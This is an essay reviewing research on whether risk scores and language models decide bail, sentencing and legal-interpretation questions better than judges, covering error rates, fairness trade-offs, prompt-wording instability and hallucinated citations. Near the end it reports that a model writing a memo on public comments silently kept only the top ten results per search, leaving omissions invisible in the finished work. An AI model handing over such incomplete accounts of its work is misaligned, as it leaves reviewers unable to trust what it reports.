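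New York's strict judges behaved much like the invented ones. They jailed additional defendants from across the whole range of predicted risk instead of starting with the riskiest. Judges in general released 48.5% of the defendants in the 1% with the highest predicted risk. Of those released, 56.3% failed to appear and police rearrested 62.7%.

To estimate what would happen if the model made every decision, Kleinberg and colleagues had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. They again used differences in leniency between judges, because many defendants whom one judge jailed resembled defendants whom a more lenient judge had released. Defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed had no such counterparts, so the researchers repeated the simulation under different assumptions about how much riskier those people were than their files suggested.

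The simulated gains were large. If the model jailed the same share of defendants as the judges did, it could reduce crime by up to 24.7%. If it allowed the same amount of crime, it could reduce jailing by up to 41.9%. A court could choose either gain or a mix of smaller ones, but not both in full, because releasing more people would offset some or all of the reduction in crime. The term "crime" is misleading because the study mainly counted failures to appear. A 24.7% reduction would therefore mean about a quarter fewer missed court dates, which is a real benefit but different from a quarter fewer robberies.

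According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the model could achieve these gains while also reducing racial disparities. The gains also held up when the analysis allowed for one kind of omitted payoff, in which judges care about a defendant's job or marriage. Judges were most likely to release high-risk people whose current charge was minor, and they treated low-risk people as dangerous when the current charge was serious. They seem to have given the charge, the most noticeable fact in a bail hearing, more weight than it deserved as a predictor.

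The researchers also trained a second model to imitate the judges instead of predicting crime, and it did better at reducing crime than the judges it imitated. Such a model learns how judges usually weigh the facts on file and leaves out whatever makes them depart from their usual practice. Some of those departures must have had good reasons, like the hospital visit in the bail example. But on balance they made the decisions worse, as one would expect if much of the variation was noise.

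### Mistakes that a judge's values can't explain

A New York judge might reply that she weighs charges heavily because a robber who skips court does more harm than a shoplifter who does. If so, her decisions reflect her values and do not show that she predicted badly. Researchers have to rule this out before calling such decisions prediction mistakes. The UChicago Crime Lab (2024), which also studied New York City judges, defines a "systematic prediction mistake" as a decision that comes from misjudging how likely a group of defendants is to miss court, given their recorded characteristics, rather than from the judge's preferences about who should face bail.

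*Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) develops a statistical test for such mistakes. An invented example shows the kind of reasoning it uses. Suppose a judge releases many local people with a history of missing court, and half of those she releases miss it again. She also jails 60 of every 100 defendants from out of town. Her lenient colleagues release 90 of every 100 similar out-of-towners, of whom 12 miss court. Even if the 10 they jailed would all have missed it too, the total would be 22 in 100. So at most 22 of the 60 she jailed, or 37%, would have missed court, a lower rate than among the locals she released.

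She has therefore released people whose average risk is 50% and jailed people whose average risk is at most 37%. A judge could defend a very strict or very lenient threshold, but no single threshold produces this result if she knows the risks. She could deny misjudging them only by saying that a missed court date matters more when the defendant comes from out of town. So researchers must still assume which characteristics may affect a judge's values, but they don't need to know how she weighs jail against crime.

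Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Rambachan applied this approach to the New York data and estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes about the risk of misconduct. Some of the other 80% may make them too. He then simulated replacing judges with a statistical rule. The results were better than those of judges alone when the rule replaced only the decisions in which judges made systematic mistakes. When it replaced every decision, whether the results were better depended on how one weighs needless jailing against misconduct. One likely reason is that judges who make no detectable mistakes sometimes use information that the rule lacks.

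This is weaker support for automation than the headline figures from New York, but I find it hard to dismiss as support for some automation.

### A score that courts actually use

The Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, is much simpler than the New York model. It gives a defendant points for his age and criminal history and does not use race or gender. The weights seem to come from an ordinary regression, rounded to whole numbers so the points are easy to add up. The scores estimate the risk that he will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A second formula combines them with local policy, such as how much misbehaviour a county will tolerate, and recommends either cash bail or release on a signature. A defendant released on a signature pays nothing unless he breaks the terms of his release.

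Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed an experiment with the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin. It covered 1,891 first arrests. Chance determined whether the judge saw the PSA's recommendation, and seeing it made no significant difference to accuracy. The researchers could calculate the recommendation in every case, so they could also ask how the score would have done by itself. In the cases where the judge did not see it, the two compared as follows:

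| | PSA recommended release on a signature | PSA recommended cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge chose release on a signature | 510 | 195 |
| Judge chose cash bail | 89 | 149 |

The judge required cash in 238 of these 943 cases, or 25%. The PSA would have required it in 344, or 36%.

Selective labels remain a problem for only some of the defendants. The judge released the 195 people for whom only the PSA recommended cash bail, so the records show how they behaved. Nobody knows how the 89 people for whom only the judge required cash bail would have behaved if released on a signature. The researchers therefore calculated the best and worst results that the PSA could have had. In the best case, all 89 would have behaved well, and following the PSA would have avoided 89 needless demands for cash. Even then, it would have led to more needless demands than the judge made if at least 90 of the 195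 behaved well, which is very likely because only 18% of all arrestees missed court.

The full analysis confirmed that the PSA would have required cash needlessly more often than the judge did, for all three outcomes. The difference was especially large for non-white arrestees, even though the PSA does not use race as an input. On the opposite error, releasing someone who then misbehaves, the researchers mostly found no statistically significant difference. Whether the judge is preferable overall depends on how bad each error is relative to the other. For violent crime, the judge was preferable if a needless demand for cash is at least 0.35 times as bad as releasing someone who then commits a violent crime. For missed court dates, the equivalent ratio was 1.63. Below those ratios the evidence was unclear, and no ratio between 0.01 and 100 clearly favoured the PSA.

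The same study gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, a language model from 2024, which was also harsher than the judge. Language models have improved greatly since then, so this result is weak evidence about current ones. The PSA results are provisional too, because they come from one county and about 40% of the cases enrolled in the experiment, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of their method. Cash bail also doesn't always lead to jail, since some defendants pay and go home.

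### Why the two studies disagree

The New York researchers tested a model that could find complicated patterns in a large set of local cases, while the Wisconsin study compared a judge with the PSA, a short list of points. Because these are different tools, the simulated gains from New York are not evidence that the PSA works.

This can't be the whole explanation, though. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report mixed evidence on whether machine learning predicts crime better than older methods. A criminal file holds few facts compared with an image or a recording, so it may contain few complicated patterns. Rounding the weights doesn't necessarily make predictions much worse, and *Psychological AI* describes a method that deliberately rounds them to improve predictions.

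The cut-off between release and bail probably also matters. Kleinberg and colleagues compared their model with judges at the same jailing rate or the same crime rate, so the model could do better only by selecting better whom to jail. The Wisconsin comparison used the county's cut-off, under which the PSA recommended cash bail much more often than the judge required it. When most people behave well, a harsher decision-maker will usually require cash bail needlessly more often, even if it ranks people sensibly. Only 5% of the arrestees had a new violent offence on record, so a rule that never required cash bail would have been right about violence roughly 95% of the time. To learn whether the PSA ranks people better or worse than the judge does, researchers would have to adjust its cut-off until it recommended cash bail as often as the judge required it.

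In 2003, Virginia introduced a sentencing score meant to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a simulation in which judges always followed the score's recommendations. Sentences were shorter and fewer people went to prison, but reoffending rose slightly. The simulation assumed that imprisoned offenders, if released, would have behaved like released offenders with the same score, so it may underestimate the rise in reoffending.

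### How accurate are the tools in use?

Researchers usually measure a risk tool by its "area under the curve", or AUC. This is the probability that the tool gave a higher score to a randomly chosen defendant who missed court than to a randomly chosen one who came, counting a tie as half. Suppose two defendants who missed court scored 3 and 5, and three who came scored 1, 2 and 4. There are six ways to pair a defendant who missed court with one who came, and the one who missed court has the higher score in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Flipping a coin would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect tool would have an AUC of 1.

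According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, a systematic review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS, found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. For tools used at sentencing, studies of more than 500 people found values from 0.57 to 0.75. Given one defendant who had the predicted outcome and one who did not, a typical pretrial tool gives the first a higher risk score about two times in three. This is clearly better than chance and could help a court that handles thousands of cases, but it is weak evidence about any one defendant.

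An AUC also leaves out much of what a court needs to know. It is the same wherever the county sets its cut-off, so it can't show whether a tool is too harsh. It doesn't show whether the tool's probabilities are right, either. If a tool reported double everyone's true risk, 20% instead of 10% and 60% instead of 30%, it would rank people in the same order as a tool that reported the true risks, and would have the same AUC. Checking the probabilities requires a measure of calibration, which very few studies of these tools report. Because judges announce decisions and not scores, there is usually no judges' AUC to compare with the tool's.

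### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida. According to techyes' *Pretrial risk assessment algorithms research* (2024), only 20% of the people the program predicted would commit violent crimes did so within two years. The program was also more likely to label black defendants than white defendants as future criminals.

The 20% figure means little without knowing how common violent crime was. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 defendants, 50 will commit a violent crime. A tool flags 35 of those 50, along with 140 of the other 950. Only 20% of its 175 warnings are right, yet the people it flags are four times as likely as the average defendant to commit a violent crime. A judge could reasonably use such a warning to order closer supervision, but jailing everyone flagged would mean jailing 140 people who would not have committed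 a violent crime.

The racial disparity started a longer argument. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high score meant about the same for both races, since similar shares of high-scoring black and white defendants went on to reoffend. ProPublica had asked a different question, namely how often people who did not reoffend had received a high score. Both sides could be right, as an invented tool applied to two groups shows:

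| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 |
| Reoffended | 50 | 20 |
| High score, reoffended | 35 | 14 |
| High score, did not reoffend | 15 | 6 |
| Low score, reoffended | 15 | 6 |
| Low score, did not reoffend | 35 | 74 |
| Share of high scorers who reoffended | 35 of 50 (70%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Share of non-reoffenders with a high score | 15 of 50 (30%) | 6 of 80 (7.5%) |

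A high score means a 70% chance of reoffending in either group, and in both groups the tool gives a high score to 70% of those who reoffend. Yet among people who would not reoffend, those in group A are four times as likely to get a high score as those in group B.

The cause is the difference in base rates, meaning the share of each group that reoffends. Let p be the base rate, T the share of reoffenders who get a high score, and V the share of high scorers who reoffend, known as the predictive value. Then:

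share of non-reoffenders with a high score = T × p / (1 − p) × (1 − V) / V

With T and V both at 0.7, the formula gives 30% when p is 0.5 and 7.5% when p is 0.2. If two groups have different base rates, the tool makes mistakes, and T and V are the same for both groups, then the share on the left of the formula must differ between them.

If we required equal error rates instead, the tool would have to give high scores to 24 of the 80 non-reoffenders in group B, or 30%, while still identifying 14 reoffenders. But only 14 of the group's 38 high scorers would reoffend, so a high score would mean a 37% risk in group B and a 70% risk in group A. A judge who treated the two scores alike would be jailing members of group B on much weaker grounds.

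Replacing the tool with a judge does not remove this conflict, because the arithmetic applies to anyone who sorts people into high and low risk and sometimes gets it wrong. A formula has the advantage that outsiders can count its errors and argue over which kind of equality matters more. That choice is moral, and it affects what counts as evidence of fairness. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a review of 11 studies, which found that pretrial tools were generally about as valid for different racial and ethnic groups, although three studies found lower validity for defendants of colour. The review judged validity mainly by predictive value, and comparing error rates might have given a different result.

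### Arrests measure policing as well as crime

So far "reoffended" has meant that a person committed another crime, but courts only have records of arrests and convictions, which depend on what victims report and where police patrol. Suppose 40% of the people in each of two neighbourhoods commit another crime. Police arrest half of these offenders in one neighbourhood and a quarter in the other. The records will show reoffending rates of 20% and 10%, and a tool trained on them will rate the first neighbourhood's residents as twice as risky.

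Testing the tool on new arrests would not expose the error, because the same policing produced them. The tool would look accurate, and its predictive value could even be equal for both neighbourhoods. Leaving race out of the inputs doesn't solve this, since other inputs can be related to race. For instance, nearly every tool uses age, and Black defendants in the United States tend to be younger than white defendants.

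For this reason, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put more trust in studies that measure failures to appear, which depend less on how a place is policed. This favours the New York study, whose main results concern missed court dates. But even a missed court date is a crude measure of the risk that bail is supposed to control, because a defendant who was in hospital on the day of his hearing is recorded the same way as one who fled the state.

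## Do language models apply the law better than judges?

Court records can't show whether a judge has read a contract correctly or followed the right precedent, so researchers comparing judges with language models on such questions must first decide what counts as a correct answer. On a problem with a fairly clear legal answer, the best models have followed the law more reliably than federal judges did. Where the law leaves room for choice, the answer can depend on which company made the model, or on whether the question ends in "yes or no" or "no or yes".

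### A war crimes appeal

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on a case that American federal judges had already decided in an experiment. In that experiment, reported in *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, Spamann and Kloehn (2016) gave each judge 55 minutes to decide a real appeal from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, using made-up briefs. They varied whether the defendant was sympathetic or unsympathetic, which had no legal relevance, and whether the lower court's decision followed an earlier ruling or conflicted with it.

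Spamann and Klöhn surveyed law professors, who expected the precedent to matter more than the defendant's character. Instead, sympathy influenced the judges' decisions and the precedent did not. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) compared 31 judges with 91 students from elite American law schools. The students followed the precedent and disregarded the defendant's character. GPT-4o behaved like the students. Posner and Saran tried to prompt it to decide more like a human judge, but did not succeed.

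Posner and Saran write that the model followed the law more accurately than the judges, but they don't conclude that it was the better judge. They see the judges' willingness to depart from a rule as a strength, because following it sometimes leads to a bad outcome. They also make the argument about law students that Posner used in his lecture. Norton, a US bankruptcy judge, found this funny. It is not a strong argument, because people have many reasons for not wanting students on the bench, such as their lack of experience, and these need not include students' willingness to follow precedent.

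The experiment is also limited evidence about judges. It divided 31 judges among four versions of a case, or about eight per version. Spamann and Kloehn describe the precedent as weak, so a judge who declined to follow it was not necessarily ignoring the law.

### A car accident and two states' laws

The second experiment used more judges and a much less dramatic case. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes each to decide a lawsuit over a car accident. Each judge had to determine whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied, which could decide whether the injured person's damages were capped.

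Which state's law governed depended on where the judge was supposed to be sitting. Wyoming's courts follow a rule and apply the law of the place of the accident. South Dakota's courts follow a standard and apply the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. That may well be the state where both parties live, even if they crashed in the other one. The researchers varied the court, the state of the accident, and whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic, which made eight versions.

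Posner and Saran gave this case to newer models in *Silicon Formalism*, published in January 2026. GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro both reached the legally correct result every time, compared with 52% of the time for the judges.

"Correct" here means following the law, so any departure from it counts as an error. Posner and Saran took this definition from Klerman and Spamann to keep the results comparable. They acknowledge that it may be unfair to judges who were applying South Dakota's standard, because a standard gives judges discretion to reach a result that a surface reading of the law would not support. They leave open whether never departing from the law makes the models better or worse judges.

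The judges' score of 52% on a question with two possible answers may partly reflect their use of an older rule, rather than guessing. Spamann and Klerman reported in a 2023 summary that judges who were supposed to apply the modern standard tended to apply the older place-of-accident rule. If every judge had done that, with half assigned to each court, the Wyoming half would all have been right and the South Dakota half all wrong, for a score of 50% without any guessing. The real judges were less consistent, since even under the clear rule their decisions were less predictable than the researchers had expected. Klerman and Spamann noted in a 2021 draft that many also awarded full compensation where the law seemed to require a cap. So some of the errors may reflect a view that injured people should be fully compensated, and others may reflect outdated knowledge of the law. Only the first kind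 has much to do with the discretion that Posner and Saran defend.

The judges in this larger experiment, which used a different kind of case, did not favour the more sympathetic party. The claim that sympathy influences judges therefore rests on the smaller war crimes study.

GPT-5's perfect score has limits too. The test covered eight versions of one accident, and repeating them would not add new legal problems. Klerman and Spamann's paper had been public since 2021, so GPT-5's training text may have included a discussion of the answers. The judges also worked alone, while in a real case a clerk would normally research a technical point like this one. Even so, GPT-5's 100% is far above the judges' 52%, and it is hard to believe that a litigant with a simple choice-of-law problem would have been worse off with GPT-5.

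### Law or justice, on instruction

In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) made a broader comparison through six experiments, using short invented cases in which a legal rule conflicted with fairness. They collected about 50,000 decisions from lay people, legal professionals (including judges) and three models from 2024 or 2025: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

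People weighed the legal rule against the fairness of the result, but the models did not. When Katz and Zamir told them to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice, both in their decisions and in the reasons they gave. When told to decide by justice, they disregarded the legal rules. Suppose a lease allows eviction for late rent, and a tenant pays a day late because her bank's computers failed. Human judges might disagree about whether to evict her, and each might see some merit in the other side. A model of this kind would probably evict her under the first instruction and let her stay under the second, so the person who writes the instruction would largely determine the outcome.

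Asking people to give reasons, or showing them precedents, changed their decisions, but neither had much effect on the models. In *Judge AI*, precedent did strongly affect GPT-4o, probably because the earlier ruling was the only law on the point in the war crimes case. A precedent probably adds little when a model already follows a written rule.

The models became somewhat less rigid, though still far more rigid than people, when they were told to consider sympathy for the litigants or asked to predict what a judge would decide instead of deciding themselves. In the lecture that the University of Chicago Law School covered, Posner attributed the models' formalism to learning from the "official story" of law, meaning the formal reasoning in published opinions, without access to what really moved the judges. But if a model's predictions of judges' decisions are less formalist than its own decisions,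 it must have learned at least a little about how judges depart from that story.

Katz has found a similar gap outside court. His research page, *AI and the Law*, describes experiments in which people sometimes gave up contractual rights, or shared a loss, when the other party was in real hardship. GPT-4o almost never shared a loss and treated strict enforcement as legally and morally right.

The models also varied much less than people. Katz and Zamir consider consistency generally a virtue but also discuss its drawbacks, and on his research page Katz lists it as one of five qualities to test, along with accuracy, bias, sensitivity and persuasiveness. Low variation is easy to mistake for accuracy. In *A Noise Audit of LLM Reasoning in Legal Decisions*, a small hackathon project by Ng, Reese and Zeneli, two models gave almost the same answers each time they repeated a task of predicting legal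 outcomes, but were about as accurate as a coin flip. A hackathon paper is weak evidence about models in general, but it shows that consistent answers can be inaccurate.

### How a consistent model can be arbitrary

A language model produces text by calculating a probability for each possible next word and then choosing one. The operator can set it to choose at random, in proportion to those probabilities, or to always choose the most likely word. With the second setting, a model will answer "yes" practically every time whether it gives "yes" a probability of 51% or 99%, so repeating the question doesn't show how close the probabilities were.

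Suppose a court asks such a model whether an insurance policy covers an accident, and tries four wordings of the question. The numbers are invented:

| Wording | Probability of "covered" | Answer in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| "Is he covered, yes or no?" | 54% | Covered, 100 times |
| "Is he covered, no or yes?" | 47% | Not covered, 100 times |
| Two options, "covered" listed first | 52% | Covered, 100 times |
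| Two options, "not covered" listed first | 46% | Not covered, 100 times |

The model gives the same answer every time it sees the same wording, so someone who tested only one of these wordings would find no noise. But if we count "covered" as 1 and "not covered" as 0, the answers across the four wordings have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, which is the variance of a coin toss. The model's answer is arbitrary because it depends on the order of two words, which no party could defend as a reason for winning or losing.

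Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, found this kind of instability in real models. They took 138 scenarios based on insurance contracts, including a dispute over whether a satnav is a car "accessory", and asked 14 downloadable models and GPT-4 about each one in nine ways. Some versions reversed the order of the options, and others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement. Slight changes of format could lead to very different conclusions. Random word choice can't explain the differences, because the team read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly from the models. They also compared the models' answers with those of 1,338 people who had judged the same scenarios, and found at best a moderate correlation.

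This test was harder for the models than ordinary use. It mostly required one-word answers, whereas recent models usually work through a problem before answering. Several versions of the question contained the word "not", which earlier research had found difficult for language models, so some of the changes in outcome may be misreadings. The human participants did not answer all nine versions, and the framing effects among magistrate judges show that wording affects people too. But a litigant can't choose how a judge words the question in their own mind. Purushothama and colleagues warn that a party with an interest in the outcome could exploit a model's sensitivity to wording by trying different versions until one produces the answer the party wants.

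Commercial models have shown similar problems. According to Harvard Law School, Carissa Chen, a fellow there in 2024 and 2025, put 100 questions of interpretation to 16 versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, in more than 800,000 queries. Telling a model that red is the best colour in the world affected its answer on whether a tomato is a vegetable. The same model could also give a different answer a few months later, which would be a problem for a court that had relied on the first one.

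The order of evidence also affects language models, even a fairly recent one. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 simplified criminal cases, varying whether the incriminating or the exonerating evidence came first and whether the model had to give an opinion on guilt halfway through. Earlier research had found that such details influence people, including judges. They clearly influenced GPT-4o and had less effect on GPT-5.2, and careful instructions did not reliably remove the effect. A model that is unaffected by a defendant's charm may therefore still be affected by when his alibi is presented.

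But in a recent experiment described in *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026), models predicted the consensus meaning of disputed words about as well as judges did. This is compatible with the instability, because a model can match most people on most words and still give inconsistent answers on words whose meaning is a close call. Disputes over those words are more likely to reach a judge.

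Chen suggests using the instability as a warning. If many models give the same answer under many wordings, the language is probably clear, and if they disagree, it may be ambiguous. That seems sensible, but her example of a clear case is whether a car is a vehicle, which most judges could decide without the models.

### Five models and a broken contract

If a court fixed the wording of every question and used only one model, its decisions would look perfectly consistent, but someone would still have had to pick the model. Rizner's post on Vanderbilt Law School's website, *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, shows how much that choice can matter. For a 2025 working paper, he and Matthew Krzus collected 158,388 pieces of advice from five models about what economists call efficient breach. Suppose a carpenter has promised a table to a customer who would lose $500 without it, and a second customer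 offers him $800 more. The carpenter can break his promise, pay the first customer the $500, and still be $300 better off. Some lawyers think he has done nothing wrong, because a contract is only a choice between performing and paying, while others think he has broken a moral promise.

When not told to act as a lawyer, GPT-5 advised breaking the contract 100% of the time, Google's Gemini Pro 71.3% and Claude Opus 4.1 3.9%. All five models correctly calculated that breach became profitable at about $2,001, but they gave different weight to the same facts, as judges do when they set different thresholds for jail.

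Telling the models to act as the client's attorney did not consistently bring their advice closer together. It raised the rate at which Claude Opus 4.1 advised breach by 24.4 percentage points and lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate by 21.0 points, while GPT-5 stayed at 100%. A clause that set the damages in advance made the models advise breach more often, by 8.9 points on average, and psychologists have found that people react to such clauses in the same way.

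The working paper comes from Filevine, a legal software company where Rizner is a product manager, and it concerns advice to clients, not rulings. A judge would only have to decide what the carpenter owes if he breaks his promise, not whether he should break it. The results therefore don't contradict GPT-5's perfect score on the car accident, where the law supplied an answer. They suggest that a model's consistency is less valuable where the law doesn't settle the question, because a court that bought a different product would decide the other way just as consistently. The gap between 3.9% and 100% is wider than the gap between the strictest and the most generous Miami judges on Colombian asylum claims, though the first gap comes from comparing different advisers on the same problems.

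Rizner recommends that lawyers disclose which model and prompts they use, test important advice on several models, and consider naming a "model of record" in the contract. The parties would then know in advance which model will be used, but naming it would give them no reason to think that it interprets contracts correctly.

### Should judges use models to interpret the law?

*Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, January 2026) argues that language models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers. It addresses two groups of enthusiasts. One, which includes the judge who asked about the trampoline, would let a model help determine what a word means. The other is more ambitious and would have it decide whole cases and write the opinions. Adam Unikowsky, an appellate lawyer, has tried this by giving Claude entire case files.

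Their first objection is that the published experiments are unreliable. When they re-examined the enthusiasts' own examples, small changes to the model, its settings or the question often altered the result, and sometimes changed who would win the case. They compare a judge who asks a chatbot one question to a pollster who interviews one person and makes up the questions on the spot. The comparison is fair, and it suggests a remedy. A court could test a model on many wordings of a question before relying on it, as pollsters test a questionnaire.

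The second objection, which is harder to answer with more testing, is that a method can be perfectly reliable and still measure the wrong thing. If researchers asked a huge sample of breakfast-cereal buyers for the temperature of the sun, they might get the same number every time, but they would learn only what cereal buyers believe. Likewise, a model's stable answer about "landscaping" is evidence of what the word means only if it matches how people use the word. Enthusiasts often point to how convincing a model's opinion reads, but Grimmelmann and colleagues reply that the experiments show how easily a machine can write convincing legal prose without the reasoning that is supposed to produce it.

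How much this matters depends on the task. The process hardly matters for the car accident, because any lawyer can compare the answer with the rule. For the meaning of an ordinary word, researchers can at least compare the model's answer with a survey of people, as Purushothama and colleagues did. The objection is strongest for a whole judgment in a disputed case, because nobody has an independent answer and readers must assess the judgment mostly by the quality of its reasons. Even there, human opinions are a doubtful standard. Judges seem to rely on fewer factors than they claim, so their published reasons may also be a poor record of how they decided.

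Grimmelmann and colleagues take no position on whether a machine could ever judge. They note that courts accepted trademark surveys as a way of finding out what people think only after supporters had justified the method, and they want enthusiasts for language models to justify theirs too.

### Invented citations and the models of 2026

Many of the models in these experiments are now well out of date, and some of their faults have probably shrunk, as the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 suggests. In August 2026, Ho and Martin put the best model's score on LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, at nearly 89%. They also describe a recent blind comparison in which contract law professors preferred AI answers to those of other professors about 75% of the time. The professors rated 3.5% of the AI answers as harmful, compared with nearly 40% of the answers by one of their colleagues.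 Professors may prefer an answer that isn't correct, and Grimmelmann and colleagues would say that models are good at writing fluent prose, but fluency is less able to explain the harm ratings.

Invented sources remain the best-known fault. Ho and Martin cite tests in which leading AI tools for legal research "hallucinated" (produced false or unsupported material) between 17% and 33% of the time, although their makers had claimed that searching a real database would prevent invented authorities. Those tests date from 2024, and Ho and Martin give no comparable rate for the models of 2026. They mention a database of more than 1,800 legal decisions worldwide that discuss alleged or proven hallucinations, but that count rises as more lawyers use the software and more judges look for mistakes, so it can't show whether the rate is going up or down.

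Their own trials suggest that the choice of product matters a great deal. When they asked an AI tool from Westlaw, a legal database that many judges already use, to list all federal crimes, it invented 121 provisions and found fewer than half as many crimes as a general-purpose Google product. In August 2026 they asked it to compare ten states' laws on open government meetings. It analysed a municipal pensions law for Pennsylvania and gave no answer for Tennessee. Claude Fable 5, a model released this year, also made mistakes, but its answer was substantially better for at least seven of the ten states. This is awkward for courts, because judges report using specialised legal products more than general ones, presumably because they believe the specialised ones are safer.

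Stanford researchers built a system around a language model to search statutes. In a 2010 dissent, Justice Stephen Breyer of the US Supreme Court attached a 43-page list of federal officials who could be dismissed only for good reason. The system recovered 93% of the list in under an hour and identified at least eight more officials who plausibly belonged on it. One was the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, whose protection from dismissal the Court struck down about a decade after the dissent.

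Newer models can still accept a false premise. Ho and Martin gave one model questions from a real appeal about TikTok, and its first reply on one precedent included arguments that the government's lawyer had reached only after the judge pressed him. But when a question misdescribed what another precedent had decided, the model accepted the description and reasoned from it. This is a serious weakness in a model that reads lawyers' briefs, because lawyers routinely describe precedents in ways that suit their clients.

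Other omissions can't be seen in the finished work. Ho and Martin asked Claude Fable 5 whether a federal agency had properly answered the objections to its repeal of some environmental rules. In 18 minutes, it found the 88,800 public comments, downloaded more than 500,000 words of them, and wrote a structured memo with precise citations. The researchers didn't see that it had kept just the top ten results of each search until they went through its individual steps. A judge who read only the memo could have checked every citation and still not known which objections were missing.

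## Does a judge who reviews a machine's output catch its errors?

A judge who reviews a machine's work can make two kinds of mistakes. She can approve a wrong answer, for example by trusting a memo that leaves out the most important objections, or replace a right answer with a wrong one. People who want a human in the loop mostly worry about the first kind, but the second may do as much damage in bail courts, where researchers have the best data.

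### When review adds errors

Suppose a machine gets a share e of its cases wrong. A reviewer corrects a share c of those errors, but she also spoils a share w of the answers that were right. Review reduces the number of errors only if

c × e > w × (1 − e)

A judge who corrects some of a machine's errors can still increase the total by changing correct answers to wrong ones. For example, if a machine gets 1,000 of 10,000 cases wrong, a judge who catches 40% of the errors corrects 400. If she also changes 5% of the 9,000 correct answers to wrong ones, she adds 450. The court ends up with 1,050 errors, 50 more than without her review.

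Her problem is that correct answers outnumber errors nine to one, so a small rate of spoiling applies to a very large pile. The better the machine, the worse this gets. Here is the same reviewer with three different machines:

| Machine's error rate | Errors before review | Corrected | Spoiled | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3,000 | 1,200 | 350 | 2,150 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 400 | 450 | 1,050 |
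| 1% | 100 | 40 | 495 | 555 |

Her review improves the poor machine's results but makes the excellent machine's more than five times worse. A real reviewer would probably not behave the same way in all three cases. She would learn to trust the better machine and override it less, which would lower w, but she would probably also read its output less closely and miss more of its remaining errors.

Automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output, makes a judge less likely to catch errors but also less likely to change correct answers to wrong ones. If she accepts everything the machine produces, her court has the machine's error rate. A judge who distrusts machines on principle will catch more errors but also reject more correct answers, so whether her review helps or harms depends on how well she can tell the two apart.

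For yes-or-no decisions, the inequality holds exactly when more than half of the overrides are right. The reviewer in the first example overrode the machine 850 times and was right 400 times, or 47%. A court that only counts overrides can't tell whether its reviewer is good or bad. This test treats all errors as equally serious.

### The Wisconsin trial

The Dane County experiment, which supplied the comparison between a judge and the PSA, was designed mainly to test whether seeing the score improves judges' decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call it the first randomised field trial of a risk score's effect on judicial decisions. Randomisation should have made the cases with and without a score alike in other respects.

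In the data that Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed, the judge agreed with the recommendation in 75.5% of cases after seeing it and in 69.9% of cases without seeing it. Seeing the recommendation therefore added 5.6 percentage points, or about one case in 18. Most of the agreement came from the judge's decision and the formula's recommendation being based on the same criminal record, rather than from deference. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say that judges who saw the recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but that figure fits the group who did not see them.

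The judge moved towards the score, requiring cash bail from some people who would otherwise have been released on a signature and sparing others. These changes nearly cancelled out. The judge required cash bail in 25.2% of cases without the score and 25.6% with it, so the score had much more effect on who had to pay than on how many people did.

Showing the judge the recommendation did not significantly change error rates for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. To check whether the judge rejected the right recommendations, Ben-Michael and colleagues compared how often the judge correctly departed from them with and without seeing them, since some disagreement would have occurred anyway. They again found no clear improvement. They calculated that showing the score would be worthwhile only when a defendant had fairly high scores for both missing court and new crime, plus a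 warning flag for violence. Showing it in those cases alone would have cut the error rate by about one percentage point.

An earlier analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found hints that the score made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men rated as risky. The later analysis found no significant effect on accuracy for either sex.

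These were interim data. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, January 2024) summarised the results for the whole trial, which had assigned cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The commissioners, the county officials who set bail, did respond to the score. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of new crime, commissioners released 58% on a signature when they had no score and 45% when they had one. Most of the difference was a shift to bail of $500 or less. But 28% of the people in the group with scores had a new offence on record before their case ended, against 27% in the other group, and the score had no significant effect on missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

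Danser and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call best guesses. One is that the PSA sorted people badly in Dane County, where those with high scores missed court only a little more often than those with low scores. The other is that bail decisions rarely affect how people behave. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave after one kind of bail decision but not after another. If that is right, even a perfect reviewer could have done little to change what happened after the hearing.

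The county's review passed the test in the inequality, at least for violent crime. A judge who had seen the score made fewer errors than the score would have made alone. But seeing the score did not noticeably improve the judge's decisions.

### The judges who override well

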